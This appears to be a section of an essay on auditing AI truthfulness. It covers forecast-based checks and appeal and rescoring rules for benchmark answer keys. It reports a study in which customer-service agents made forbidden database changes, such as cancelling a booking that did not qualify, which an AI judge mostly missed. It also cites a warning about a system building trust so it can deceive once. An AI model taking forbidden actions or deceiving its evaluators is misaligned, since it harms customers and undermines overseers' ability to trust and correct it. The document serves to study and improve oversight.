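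Claims about an AI system's own actions are often easy to check against a record. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and shop customers. In 11 cases that human annotators confirmed, an agent changed the database although company policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify. An AI judge that read the conversations passed at least ten of the 11. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had been made. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's official scoring only 56.2% of the time, so an auditor should not assume that a consistent judge is correct.

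Forecasts take longer but can settle disputes in which neither the experts nor the AI system will change position. The auditor asks each side to predict the result of a future measurement and records the predictions before anyone makes the measurement. In 1985, a system that blamed bacteria for ulcers could have predicted that ulcers would return less often in patients cleared of the infection. Supporters of the acid theory would have had little reason to expect a large difference. The 1988 trial found a large difference, which would have been strong evidence for the system's claim.

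When a system often beats experts on such forecasts, its other claims deserve careful review, but not automatic acceptance. Evans and colleagues warn that a system could be accurate nearly all the time and still deceive people about one important matter, like a person who builds trust in order to tell a single lie. The deception would be hardest to detect on a claim that no later measurement will test.

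### Who may appeal

Evans and colleagues want evaluators to hear the developer's evidence, and they also suggest a full investigation if someone, such as the system's owner, will pay for it. Developers have the strongest reason to appeal and often the best access to evidence, but they have no reason to report a falsehood that the auditor marked true.

Suppose the model in the earlier example has an equally truthful competitor. Like the first model, it repeats 20 of the key's 50 errors, though not all the same ones, and makes 30 other mistakes. Both start with a recorded accuracy of 94%. The first developer appeals all 60 unfavourable verdicts and wins 30, and the auditor rescores both systems. The competitor gains on about 18 of the 30 corrected items and loses on the rest, where it had repeated the key's mistake.

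| | Recorded before the appeals | Recorded after the appeals | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that appeals | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Competitor that does not | 94% | 94.6% | 95% |

Rescoring every developer is necessary, but it does not make the comparison fair, because a developer with more lawyers or computing power still has an advantage.

An auditor could respond to each appeal by re-checking one verdict that favoured the developer. In this example, that would mean re-checking 60 of the 940 favourable verdicts, 20 of which are wrong. The auditor would probably find one or two of the errors, but would have about a 27% chance of finding none. This might discourage careless appeals, but it would not remove the bias.

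A better solution is to separate correcting the key from measuring the system. Successful appeals would change the key and cancel penalties, but they would not affect the published falsity rate. That rate would come from a random sample of each system's answers, which independent reviewers would judge from scratch. Developers could then appeal as often as they liked without changing their rate.

People other than the developer should be able to appeal verdicts that favour the AI. Users who followed bad advice have reason to challenge a verdict of "true", as do people the system made false statements about. Competitors have the motive and skill to look for errors, and their self-interest does little harm if reviewers don't know who submitted the evidence. All developers should have the same chance to contest the labels before the auditor publishes a ranking. Of the verifiers that Huang and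 colleagues compared with DeepFact-Eval, only SmolAgents had challenged labels during their revision. SAFE and the others were only scored on the finished labels, because none had outperformed DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

Appeals still need some limit, because an AI system can write thousands of plausible objections in an afternoon. The rule that Huang and colleagues adopted for future updates is sensible for automated challenges, since it reserves reviewers' time for systems that have done well on claims with known answers. It would be too strict for individual users, who may know the truth about just one claim.

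The auditor could charge companies a fee to appeal and refund it if they win. A developer that would gain $400 from a reversal and otherwise lose a $100 fee should appeal only if its chance of winning is above 20%. Users and people named in a false statement should pay nothing, since they usually appeal only once and may gain no money by winning.
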